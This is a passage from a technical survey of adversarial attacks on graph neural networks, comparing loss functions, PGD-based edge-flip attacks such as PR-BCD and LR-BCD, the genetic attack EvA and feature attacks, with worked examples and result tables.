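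The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a plain GCN lost on Cora-ML in experiments by Geisler and colleagues. Its accuracy before the attacks was 82.7%. The greedy column is for greedy flipping.

| Loss | Greedy, 10% of edges | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% | PGD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.1 | 1.2 | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
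| Tanh margin | 17.4 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 29.0 |

Masked cross-entropy doubled the damage of the greedy attack. For PGD, the tanh margin did the most damage at every budget, with 2.5 times the damage of cross-entropy at a budget of 1% and 1.4 times at 25%. Wasting flips hurts an attacker more when the budget is small. At 10%, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss did less than half the damage of PGD with the tanh margin, so a heuristic can look competitive with PGD because PGD was run with a weaker loss.

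The tanh margin isn't always the strongest loss. When Geisler and colleagues computed edge flips on a plain GCN and applied them to defended models, cross-entropy was slightly stronger in a few cases. On ogbn-arxiv, a smoothed relative of the Carlini-Wagner loss was stronger than the tanh margin once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. They attribute this to setting the budget as a share of all edges while attacking only the test nodes, which are 29% of the graph's nodes. Each attacked node therefore had roughly four times the usual budget, and with that many flips available, attacking confident nodes can also be worthwhile.

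### Why masked cross-entropy barely helps PGD

With PGD, masked cross-entropy did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy at a 10% budget, although it meets the conditions and works well for greedy flipping. Geisler and colleagues trace this to the projection. When the candidates' total exceeds the budget, the projection subtracts μ from every entry, and only a large enough gradient can offset this. Masked cross-entropy gives a node zero gradient once it is misclassified, so that node no longer helps to offset the subtraction.

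Suppose a perturbation of 0.5 on one edge is enough to misclassify a node, the entry for that edge is 0.6, and the projection subtracts μ = 0.04 at every step. The gradient is zero while the node is misclassified, so after three steps the entry falls to 0.48 and the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns, the entry rises, and the cycle repeats. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same zero gradient, and in one run with it, accuracy swung around 70% after about 25 steps. Greedy flipping avoids the problem because it makes whole flips and has no projection to weaken them. When a node drops out of the loss, the next flip can go to another node.

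The tanh margin keeps a small gradient on misclassified nodes, largest just past the boundary, so the attack pushes them well beyond it before turning to other nodes. Geisler and colleagues therefore relaxed their conditions so that the gradient should be largest near the boundary on both sides, and the loss should level off for confidently misclassified nodes instead of growing without limit as cross-entropy does.

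Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the losses with EvA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients and so can also optimise accuracy directly. It combines sets of flips and keeps the most damaging ones. Cross-entropy again used the budget poorly, a margin-based loss did much better, and accuracy itself did best. EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, and the researchers could not explain the whole gap by the loss alone.

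All these losses assume that each node has exactly one class. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* deals with nodes that carry several labels at once and replaces the margin with

$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \sigma\big((2y_{ic}-1)\,z_{ic}\big),$$

where C is the number of labels, $y_{ic}$ is 1 if node i has label c and 0 otherwise, and σ is here the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The attacker lowers this sum. The sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, so here too the gradient is largest where a label's score is near zero and fades for confident predictions, right or wrong.

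### The memory limit of dense attacks

PGD keeps one variable for every possible edge. A GCN needs only the edges that exist, which take up 23 MB on ogbn-arxiv. But computing the gradient for a missing edge requires storing an entry for it, and nearly all pairs of nodes are unconnected. At four bytes per entry, the full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB for PubMed, 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv and 24 TB for a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. The attack needs several times more memory because it also stores intermediate results for the gradient. Geisler and colleagues put the total at around 20 GB for PubMed and, by extrapolation, about 1 TB for ogbn-arxiv.

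Targeted attacks can run into the same limit. An attack on one node could consider only node pairs that include the target, but FGA, as Chen and colleagues defined it, computes the gradient for the whole adjacency matrix. Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark covers targeted attacks, report that many attacks and defences do not scale well to large graphs.

### PR-BCD step by step

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues introduced, runs PGD on a small random sample of the pairs and keeps changing the sample. It has seven steps:

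1. Draw a block of b random node pairs and start all their values at practically zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional flips and take one gradient step on the b values.
3. Project the values onto the budget with the same shift and clipping as in PGD.
4. Discard every pair whose value is now zero and draw new random pairs to replace them. If more than half of the pairs still have positive values, discard the weakest as well, until half of the block is free.
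5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 400 epochs in the global attacks of Geisler and colleagues.
6. Return to the epoch with the highest loss, stop drawing new pairs, and fine-tune the values for another 100 epochs with a shrinking step size.
7. Convert the values to whole flips, starting with the Δ largest entries and then trying random draws.

The earlier projection example ended with four candidates at (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0) and a budget of one flip. If those four were the whole block, more than half would have positive values. PR-BCD would therefore discard the candidates at 0.07 and 0 and replace them with two new pairs that start from practically zero. It would then optimize all four pairs together in the next epoch.

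The method depends on the projection, which sets most weak entries to zero and so marks them for replacement. The block must also be at least as large as the budget, because each pair's value is capped at 1 and so can account for at most one flip. Geisler and colleagues draw the pairs with replacement and delete duplicates, because drawing distinct pairs is slow on a graphics card. The actual block is therefore a little smaller than b.

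| Graph | Full matrix | Block size | Peak GPU memory of PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 32 MB | 1,000,000 | 0.34 GB |
| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 2,500,000 | 0.89 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 115 GB | 10,000,000 | 4.29 GB |

The attack's memory use grows with the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes, so the model's memory use becomes the bottleneck. On the Amazon graph, training a three-layer GCN took almost 30 GB, so Geisler and colleagues used a 32 GB card and recomputed some intermediate results to save memory.

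The attack on a citation graph with 111 million papers targeted only single nodes. The model was PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated rounds of neighbour averaging with one weighted sum. Its weights come from personalised PageRank, which scores how often a random walk that keeps restarting at a node visits each other node. Computing the scores exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every node, and each added or removed edge changes that matrix. But if the attacker edits only the target's incoming edges, a single row changes, and a standard formula gives the new scores without another inversion. Because PPRGo keeps only the largest scores for each node, the computation needed no longer depends on the size of the graph. The attack used blocks of 2,500 node pairs and less than 3 GB of memory.

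### The greedy variant, GR-BCD

GR-BCD combines random blocks with greedy flipping. It divides the budget evenly over a fixed number of epochs. In each epoch it draws a new block, computes the gradient, and immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients. It carries over no fractional values, so it needs no projection, step size or fine-tuning. Each block only has to hold one epoch's share of the flips, so the attack can use even less memory.

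On a plain GCN, with a budget of 10% of Cora-ML's edges, accuracy fell to 62.2% under GR-BCD, 64.5% under PR-BCD, 64.1% under greedy flipping on the full matrix and 66.2% under PGD. Random blocks therefore did not weaken the attacks here. GR-BCD's tendency not to reverse flips is a disadvantage on other models. When Geisler and colleagues directly attacked Soft Median GDC, a defended GNN that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median, it kept 74.9% accuracy under GR-BCD but only 69.0% under PR-BCD.

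### How much the block size matters

On a large graph, PR-BCD never tries most of the possible node pairs. On ogbn-arxiv, 400 epochs with blocks of 10 million pairs allow at most 4 billion draws from 14.3 billion possible pairs, so the attack misses at least 70% of them. Geisler and colleagues argue that it does not have to try every pair, since many different sets of edge flips do similar damage. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes and sometimes beat it. On larger graphs, small blocks weakened the attack, but running it for more epochs recovered some of the lost strength, which suggests that it keeps the harmful pairs it finds.

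Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased the block size from 500 pairs to 4 million and also increased the number of steps, but saw no noticeable improvement. EvA, however, improved with a larger population and more iterations. It stores each candidate solution as a list of flips, so its memory use grows with the budget rather than the number of possible edges.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues made PR-BCD stronger on large graphs, at the same block size, by dividing the target nodes into groups and attacking the groups in sequence. Each attack had a share of the budget and started from the graph left by the previous attacks. Each run therefore had fewer targets to choose from and fewer flips to place, which apparently mattered more than searching more node pairs at once.

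### LR-BCD: a limit for each node

A global budget does not limit how many edges can change at a single node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note that 5% of Cora-ML's edges is 798 changes, counting each undirected edge twice, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. PR-BCD often changed more edges at a node than it originally had. Gosch and colleagues therefore added a limit for every node, usually half its degree, rounded down, and called the attack LR-BCD, for locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent.

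LR-BCD differs substantially from PR-BCD only in its projection. PGD and PR-BCD have one budget, so they can find the closest permitted vector with a single shift μ. Adding a limit for each node creates thousands of budgets, and each flip counts towards the global budget and the budgets of its two end nodes. This makes the closest permitted vector hard to find. LR-BCD instead treats the projection as a knapsack problem. It sorts the entries from largest to smallest and accepts each one if its value still fits into all three budgets. It subtracts accepted values from those budgets and sets the other entries to zero.

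Suppose the values are again (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2), but the global budget is now 2. The first two flips share a node with a limit of 1, and no other node's limit matters. The ordinary projection only clips the negative entry, because the remaining values sum to exactly 2, and returns (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0). This puts 1.6 flips on the shared node, which exceeds its limit. LR-BCD accepts 0.9, rejects 0.7 because the node has only 0.1 left, and accepts 0.4, which gives (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0).

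LR-BCD keeps accepted entries at their full value, whereas the shift in PR-BCD lowers all of them. At the end, LR-BCD runs the same procedure again but counts every flip as 1, which produces a valid set of whole edges without random draws. Sorting adds little time, and memory still grows with the block size.

A new edge counts against the limits of both nodes it connects. When the limit is half the degree, rounded down, a node with one neighbour has a limit of zero, so the attack can never add an edge to it. In a GCN, new edges to these nodes would carry the largest weights. On ogbn-arxiv, Gosch and colleagues set the limit to a quarter of the degree, which rounds down to zero for every node with fewer than four neighbours.

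The next table gives a plain GCN's accuracy in their experiments. They left the test nodes out of the training graph and set the budget as a share of the edges around the attacked nodes, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. They used the version of Squirrel without duplicated nodes.

| Graph | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
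| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 20.1% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 6.9% |

The per-node limits reduced the accuracy loss by 2 to 8 points at the smaller budget and by 7 to 14 points at the larger one, where more nodes reached their limit. Even with the limits, LR-BCD with a 10% budget lowered the GCN's accuracy by 17 to 23 points across the four graphs.

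## Why the gradient can choose the wrong edges

PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD search over fractional edges, but a real attack flips whole ones. The best fractional solution can differ from the best set of whole flips, a difference known as the relaxation gap. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one edge's weight, but a whole flip can have a different effect, sometimes the opposite one. The gradient also measures each edge with all the others held fixed, but two flips that each raise the loss on their own can lower it when made together. Converting the fractional edges into whole ones at the end adds another error. The two gradient errors and the conversion error all appear in a GCN small enough to work out by hand.

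### A worked example

In a GCN with one layer, two classes and no nonlinearity, multiplying a node's features by the trained weights gives a number, called here the node's evidence. It is positive if the features favour the target's true class and negative if they favour the other class. Suppose the target has evidence 1 and no neighbours, so its margin is 1.

The attacker now adds an edge of weight s to a node with evidence x and k neighbours. The target's margin becomes

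$$M(s) = \frac{1}{1+s} + \frac{s\,x}{\sqrt{(1+s)(k+1+s)}}.$$

The first term shrinks because the new edge raises the target's degree and so lowers the weight of its own features. The second term is the new neighbour's contribution. At s = 0 the slope is $-1 + x/\sqrt{k+1}$, and this is what a gradient attack sees on the clean graph. For four possible neighbours, the slope and the result of the whole edge are:

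| Candidate | Evidence | Neighbours | Slope at s = 0 | Margin with the whole edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 8 | −1.83 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8 | −0.33 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 8 | −0.13 | 1.08 |

An attacker who can flip one edge and follows the steepest slope picks candidate 1, but the model still classifies the target correctly. Choosing candidate 2 would have changed the prediction. The slope overestimates the effect of candidate 1 because it doesn't account for how adding the whole edge changes the degrees. Candidate 1 has no other links, so the edge doubles its degree from 1 to 2, while candidate 2's degree only rises from 9 to 10. For candidate 4, even the sign is wrong, since the slope is negative but adding the whole edge raises the margin from 1 to 1.08.

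Now suppose there are two copies of candidate 3. Linking the target to either one lowers its margin to 0.95. Linking it to both gives

$$\frac13 + \frac{2 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 10}} \approx 1.06,$$

which is higher than before the attack. The first edge takes away half the weight of the target's own features, which costs 0.50, and adds 0.45 from the new neighbour. The second edge costs only another 0.17 and adds 0.28. An attacker would normally prefer nodes with evidence for the wrong class, but degrees couple the flips around a node in the same way whichever neighbours the attacker picks.

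The relaxation gap appears when the search can split a budget of one flip between candidates 1 and 2. The best split is roughly 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a margin of −0.068. No real graph within the budget reaches that value, since the best whole flip gives −0.059. Every permitted set of whole flips is also a permitted fractional solution, so the relaxed optimum is always at least as good for the attacker as the best set of whole flips. The loss that PGD reaches during its search can therefore overstate the damage.

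Here the gap is tiny, and sampling would almost certainly find candidate 2. Sampling works less well when flips depend on one another. PGD stores one number per pair of nodes and draws each flip independently, so it cannot represent a dependence between two flips. If two flips do damage only as a pair and each has probability 0.5, a draw contains both with probability 0.25. With ten such pairs, about one draw in a million contains all of them, and attacks usually take 20 or 100 draws.

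Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for these errors in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. They picked a node, sampled random edges at it, and compared the gradient's direction with the change in loss when they fully flipped those edges, singly and in pairs. For every node, they found several edges where the gradient's direction was wrong and several pairs whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects. This happened with both the tanh margin and cross-entropy losses. They did not report what share of all edges behaves this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much these errors weaken an attack.

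### An exact formula for interactions

In a simpler setting, the interactions have an exact formula. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) ignores the classes and asks how far a set of flips moves the nodes' representations. It treats each column of the feature matrix as a random signal with one value per node. Let $K_{vv'}$ be the average product of the values at nodes v and v′, which is positive if the two nodes tend to have similar features. If a layer simply adds up the neighbours' values, the expected squared change caused by a set P of flips is

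$$\sum_{\{u,v\}\in P} (K_{uu}+K_{vv}) \;+\; 2\!\!\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}\in P}\!\! \sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'},$$

where σ is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. The first sum holds the effect of each flip on its own, which is never negative. The second runs over pairs of flips that share a node.

Suppose $K$ has 1s on its diagonal and $K_{vv'} = 0.5$. Adding edges from $u$ to both $v$ and $v'$ gives 4 + 1 = 5. Adding one and deleting the other gives 4 − 1 = 3, because the two changes at $u$ partly cancel. The formula covers whole flips, so it has no linearisation error. But in a real GCN, the degree weights and the second layer can also make flips interact when they share no node.

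The paper derives a similar formula for the graph Laplacian, a filter that compares each node's value with those of its neighbours. It argues that two edges added at the same node reinforce each other because a certain distance obeys the triangle inequality. But that distance is an average of squared differences, which can violate the inequality. For example, if a node with value 0 gains one neighbour with value 1 and another with value −1, the two changes at that node cancel.

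Prob-PGD, the attack built on this analysis, searches for the flips that maximise the expected change. It estimates K from the node features and uses PGD's relaxation and projection. It needs no labels or trained weights. The paper compares it with random flips and with Wst-PGD, which runs the same kind of search but maximises the change to the worst-case signal. Some of the resulting accuracies are below. MUTAG contains graphs of small molecules and ENZYMES graphs of proteins. On both, the model classifies whole graphs and each attack changed 5% of the edges. GIN is a GNN that sums neighbours' features without dividing by degree.

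| Data | Model | Clean | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Cora | GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| MUTAG | GCN | 70.0% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| MUTAG | GIN | 82.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| ENZYMES | GCN | 56.3% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 44.3% |

Prob-PGD did the most damage in eight of the paper's nine comparisons, with GIN on MUTAG as the exception. But on Cora, changing 1,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random flips. In the loss experiments on Cora-ML, PGD with the tanh margin lowered a GCN's accuracy by 16.5 points with half that share of edges. The set-ups differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A large change in a node's representation does not necessarily move it across a decision boundary. The paper left out loss-based PGD and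 DICE because they depend on a specific loss, so its results don't show whether Prob-PGD beats either of them.

### Looking for the fewest flips

Another way to test a search method is to count the flips it needs. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed budget with a search for the smallest one that makes the model misclassify a given node. Its attack, MiBTack, takes a PGD step under the current budget, turns every positive entry into a whole flip, and runs the model on the result. If the model misclassifies the target, the budget shrinks by at least one edge. Otherwise it grows by at least one. MiBTack keeps the fractional values for the next gradient step, so the rounding doesn't stall the search.

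It also matters which wrong class the attack aims for. Attacks usually push a node towards the wrong class with the highest score, but another class may take fewer flips to reach. MiBTack therefore begins with a trial step towards every wrong class and continues with the most promising one.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 nodes in each of four graphs and also ran a version with greedy flipping in place of the adaptive search. Both versions misclassified every target on a GCN, with these total numbers of flips:

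| Graph | Greedy flipping | MiBTack | Extra flips with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 17% |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 9% |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 4% |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 3% |

On the three citation graphs, the average target needed fewer than two flips, so flips had little chance to interact. But on Polblogs it needed almost eight, and greedy flipping still came within 4%. Interactions around a single node may therefore matter less than the worked example suggests, at least for an undefended GCN. Both searches may also have missed better combinations, since the minimum an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

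### EvA: searching whole flips directly

Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoided the relaxation with their genetic algorithm, EvA, which they released as a preprint in 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026.

EvA numbers all N(N−1)/2 node pairs and represents each candidate attack as a list of the numbers of the pairs to flip. The list has as many entries as the budget allows flips, so no candidate can exceed the budget and the attack needs no projection. If a pair appears twice in a list, the candidate uses slightly less than the full budget.

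The standard settings keep 1,024 candidates for 500 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Apply each candidate's flips to the graph, run the model, and record the accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy means a fitter candidate.
2. Choose parents by tournament. EvA draws two candidates at random and keeps the fitter one.
3. Cross the parents. With a single cut after the second place, the lists (12, 507, 33, 908) and (77, 41, 650, 5) produce (12, 507, 650, 5). EvA makes 30 cuts.
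4. Mutate the new lists by replacing each entry with a different pair with a probability of 1%.

The best candidates pass unchanged into the next round. The model processes all of a candidate's flips together, so the accuracy reflects their interactions.

Random mutations would waste most of the search, since many node pairs are too far from the attacked nodes to affect them. EvA therefore requires each new pair to include at least one attacked node. Once a candidate perturbation makes the model misclassify a node, EvA stops choosing that node as the required attacked node for that candidate, though it can still be the other end of an edge.

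The genetic attack that Dai and colleagues tried in 2018 scored candidates by the model's loss and mutated an edge by moving one of its ends. Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt it in their own faster code and added their changes one at a time. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges around the attacked nodes, a GCN with a clean accuracy of 81.1% ended up at:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
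| Genetic attack of Dai and colleagues | 76.9% |
| The same, with EvA's mutation | 68.8% |
| The same, with accuracy as the score | 48.3% |
| EvA, with both changes | 42.0% |
| PR-BCD with the tanh margin | 58.5% |

Changing only the score moved the old genetic attack from far behind PR-BCD to well ahead of it. Genetic search had looked weak mainly because it was optimizing the wrong objective, as PGD does when it uses cross-entropy.

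### EvA against PR-BCD

The next table gives a plain GCN's accuracy in the main experiments, averaged over five random splits. Training excluded the test nodes, and PR-BCD used the tanh margin.

| Graph | Attack | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| | EvA | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 87.4% | 81.0% | 74.3% | 67.6% |
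| | EvA | 86.7% | 72.7% | 58.3% | 44.3% |
| PubMed | PR-BCD | 75.0% | 64.2% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | EvA | 72.6% | 56.2% | 42.9% | 39.1% |

EvA and the gradient attack are within 2.4 points of each other at a 1% budget, but EvA leads by 13 to 17 points at 10%. A growing lead would be expected if interactions between flips hurt the gradient attack, because more flips create more interactions. At 20%, the lead shrinks on Cora-ML and PubMed, perhaps because few nodes worth attacking remain. On two much denser graphs of Amazon products, EvA's lead at 10% is only 2 to 5 points.

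The largest gap was on GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered GAT's accuracy to 49.6% and EvA lowered it to 15.3%. Learned weights may make the gradient a poorer guide to which edges to change, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Both attacks linked mostly to nodes with few neighbours, but EvA put more flips on nodes with many neighbours and on nodes with large margins. The proof that an attacker should target the smallest margins first assumes that flips aimed at one node do not affect the others. EvA did better without following that order, which suggests that relying on this assumption makes attacks somewhat weaker on small graphs.

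PR-BCD was not always weaker than EvA, despite some claims in the paper. When the model had seen the whole graph in training, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 56.1% at a 20% budget and EvA lowered it to 57.4%, a difference well within the spread between splits. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD lowered accuracy to 66.3% and plain EvA to 66.9%, but EvA lowered it to 61.1% when the attacked nodes were split into 98 groups and attacked in turn. With limits on the changes at each node, EvA beat LR-BCD on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but LR-BCD was stronger on PubMed at budgets of 10% and above. At 20%, accuracy there was 54.1% under LR-BCD and 60.5% under EvA.

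For attacks on a single node, accuracy can only be 0 or 1 and cannot guide the search, so EvA used the tanh margin instead. PR-BCD did better with one flip, where there are no interactions between flips for the gradient to miss and an attacker could test all 2,809 pairs that include the target. EvA did better with two or more. Among the Cora-ML nodes tested with up to ten flips each, PR-BCD failed on 16 and EvA on 2.

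EvA is a strong attack, but it needs many model evaluations. Its standard settings use 1,024 × 500 = 512,000 per attack, while PR-BCD needs about 600 gradient computations. On ogbn-arxiv, EvA needs about 1.3 million evaluations, from 98 groups with 45 candidates and 300 rounds each. A researcher who owns the model can join many altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them in a single pass. On PubMed, this made EvA about as effective as PR-BCD when both ran for the same time, under a minute, and more effective when it ran longer. Someone attacking another party's system through queries would have to submit each altered graph separately, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

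Since EvA needs only a score for each candidate, it can also attack quantities that have no useful gradient. One is the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose predictions are proven not to change under a limited number of edits. In one experiment, EvA lowered this share while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

### What a win over a weak attack proves

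The damage an attack does is a lower bound on the damage that the budget allows. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, the rebuilt genetic attack of Dai and colleagues lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4.2 points, PR-BCD lowered it by 22.6, and EvA lowered it by 39.1. PR-BCD did less than 60% as much damage as EvA, although a comparison with the genetic attack alone could have suggested that PR-BCD was close to the worst case.

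The same reasoning applies when the weaker attack is a rule like DICE. If a gradient attack beats DICE by a wide margin, this shows that DICE leaves much of the possible damage undone, but not how much the gradient attack itself leaves undone. A loss to DICE is more informative, because it proves that the gradient attack missed a set of flips that a rule could find with little computation. EvA doesn't establish the worst case either. Simply dividing the targets into groups improved its results on ogbn-arxiv by more than five points, so attacks stronger than the published ones probably exist.

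## Gradient attacks on node features

A feature attack changes what the nodes contain, such as the words of a paper or the profile of a user, and leaves the edges alone. Continuous features suit gradient methods better than edges do because the search needs no relaxation and no conversion to whole edge flips. Whether an attacker can modify the features depends on the application. *The Confidence Trap* gives the example of fraud detection at a bank, where faking transactions is easier than changing a customer's age. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider text usually easier to edit than links.

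### PGD on continuous features

With fixed edges, the evasion problem becomes

$$\max_{\tilde X}\; \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A, \tilde X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde x_v - x_v\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every attacked node } v,$$

where $x_v$ is the row of X for node v and ε limits how far that row may move. The L∞ norm (p = ∞) measures the largest change in any single feature, and the L2 norm (p = 2) measures the ordinary length of the change.

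Let δ be the change at one node and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that node's features. Each PGD iteration takes a step uphill and then projects δ back into the permitted ball:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_\infty: \quad & \delta \leftarrow \max\big(-\varepsilon,\; \min(\varepsilon,\; \delta + \eta\,\text{sign}(g))\big) \\
L_2: \quad & \delta' = \delta + \eta\, g/\|g\|_2, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta' \cdot \min\big(1,\; \varepsilon/\|\delta'\|_2\big)
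\end{aligned}$$

The L∞ projection clips each entry to [−ε, ε], and the L2 projection scales the whole vector down to length ε if it is longer. If a step ends at (0.3, −0.4, 1.2), which has length 1.3, and ε is 0.5, the L∞ projection gives (0.3, −0.4, 0.5) and the L2 projection gives about (0.12, −0.15, 0.46). Neither needs the bisection that PGD on edges uses.

The same ε allows much larger changes under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. On ogbn-arxiv, where each node has 128 continuous features, an L∞ attack can change every feature by ε, for a total L2 change of 11.3ε. Newly added nodes have no original features to stay close to, so *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts their features to a fixed range.

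### Flipping words

Cora's word features are either 0 or 1, so the relaxation from the edge attack carries over directly:

$$\tilde X = X + (1 - 2X) \circ S.$$

S again holds the fractional flips, and the factor 1 − 2X gives their direction, as C does for edges. The projection is the same as for edges, and so is the final step, which keeps the Δ largest entries or draws random samples. Cora's vocabulary has 1,432 words, so an attack on one node has 1,432 variables. An attack on every node has 3.9 million variables, slightly more than the number of node pairs.

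The budget counts flipped words because the L∞ and L2 norms are of little use here. Each flip changes an entry by exactly 1, so an L∞ budget below 1 allows no flips and a budget of 1 allows any number of them. An L2 budget of ε allows up to ⌊ε²⌋ flips, which is again a word count.

Some attacks skip the relaxation. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020) gives words to nodes that the attacker adds to the graph. It sets the feature with the largest gradient to 1, recomputes the gradient and repeats. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) sums each feature's gradient over all nodes of a graph, picks the K features with the largest totals, and shifts them by a fixed amount on r chosen nodes. The total number of changes, rK, must stay within the budget. Summing saves work, but a feature's gradients can cancel out when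 changing it helps the attacker at one node and hurts at another.

### How a change reaches other nodes

*GraphDefense* (2019) writes a two-layer GCN with altered features as

$$Z = \text{softmax}\Big(\hat A\,\sigma\big(\hat A (X+\delta) W^{(1)}\big) W^{(2)}\Big).$$

Unlike an edge flip, a feature change leaves $\hat A$ unchanged, so the logits are linear in δ until a hidden value crosses zero. Up to that point, their gradient gives the exact effect of flipping a word, and the effects of multiple flips add up. The errors that made gradients unreliable for edges are therefore much smaller for features.

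If all hidden values stay positive, the scores change by $\hat A^2 \delta W^{(1)} W^{(2)}$. Suppose node u has two neighbours, v and w, which have no other links. Counting self-links, u, v and w have degrees 3, 2 and 2. The edge between u and v has weight $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, u's self-link has weight 1/3 and v's has weight 1/2. As before, a single number represents each node's evidence for the true class. The attacker edits v's words so that v's evidence falls by 1. The table shows how much each node's value falls.

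| Node | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| v, the edited node | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| u, its neighbour | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| w, two steps away | 0 | 0.17 |

The 0.34 at u is the sum of 0.14 from its self-link, which passes on a third of the 0.41 it already had, and 0.20 from its link to v (0.41 × 0.50). The change reaches w only in the second layer, through u.

If every node has evidence 1, the final score of u is 1.12 with two such neighbours and 4.07 with 99. Removing one neighbour's evidence lowers the score by 30% with two neighbours and by 0.9% with 99. Removing u's own evidence lowers it by 40% and 12%, respectively. A few word changes therefore do little to a well-connected node, whether the attacker makes them at the node itself or at a neighbour.

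### Edges and words in one budget

Ngo and colleagues define a single budget for both kinds of change:

$$\sum_{u,k} |X_{uk} - \tilde X_{uk}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - \tilde A_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

One word then counts the same toward the budget as one edge, although an edge can bring in a neighbour's entire text. In the small graph above, suppose each node has 20 words that contribute 0.05 each to its evidence. Adding one word to u that counts 0.05 against the true class lowers u's score by 0.02. Linking u to an otherwise unconnected node with evidence −1 lowers it by 0.42, as much as 19 such words. This ratio depends on the weights and degrees, so no fixed conversion rate can make words and edges equivalent.

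Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem with separate limits for edges and features. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, make the rate explicit by measuring an attack as

$$\alpha\,\|A - \tilde A\| + \beta\,\|X - \tilde X\|,$$

though someone still has to choose α and β.

An attack with a single budget for feature and edge changes has to compare the two as it searches. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) does this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from an entry's present value to its flipped value. The attack ranks all word features and all edges by this score, then flips whichever of the two top candidates scores higher. For edges, averaging partly corrects the error from using only the gradient at the present value.

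### Feature attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested feature versions of five attacks against four undefended GNNs on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Each attack used the gradients or scores of a surrogate. The ranks below cover evasion and poisoning with budgets of one to five changes, and an attack that was always the strongest would rank 1. The other columns give the misclassification rate of a GCN after one change at test time, for the feature version and the ordinary edge version of each attack. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target.

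| Attack | Average rank, feature version | Cora, feature | Cora, edge | PubMed, feature | PubMed, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.52 | 29.3% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |
| FGA | 2.56 | 27.2% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| PR-BCD | 3.23 | 31.1% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 29.6% |
| SGA | 3.59 | 28.5% | 26.3% | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| PGD | 4.10 | 29.6% | 29.3% | 35.1% | 34.1% |

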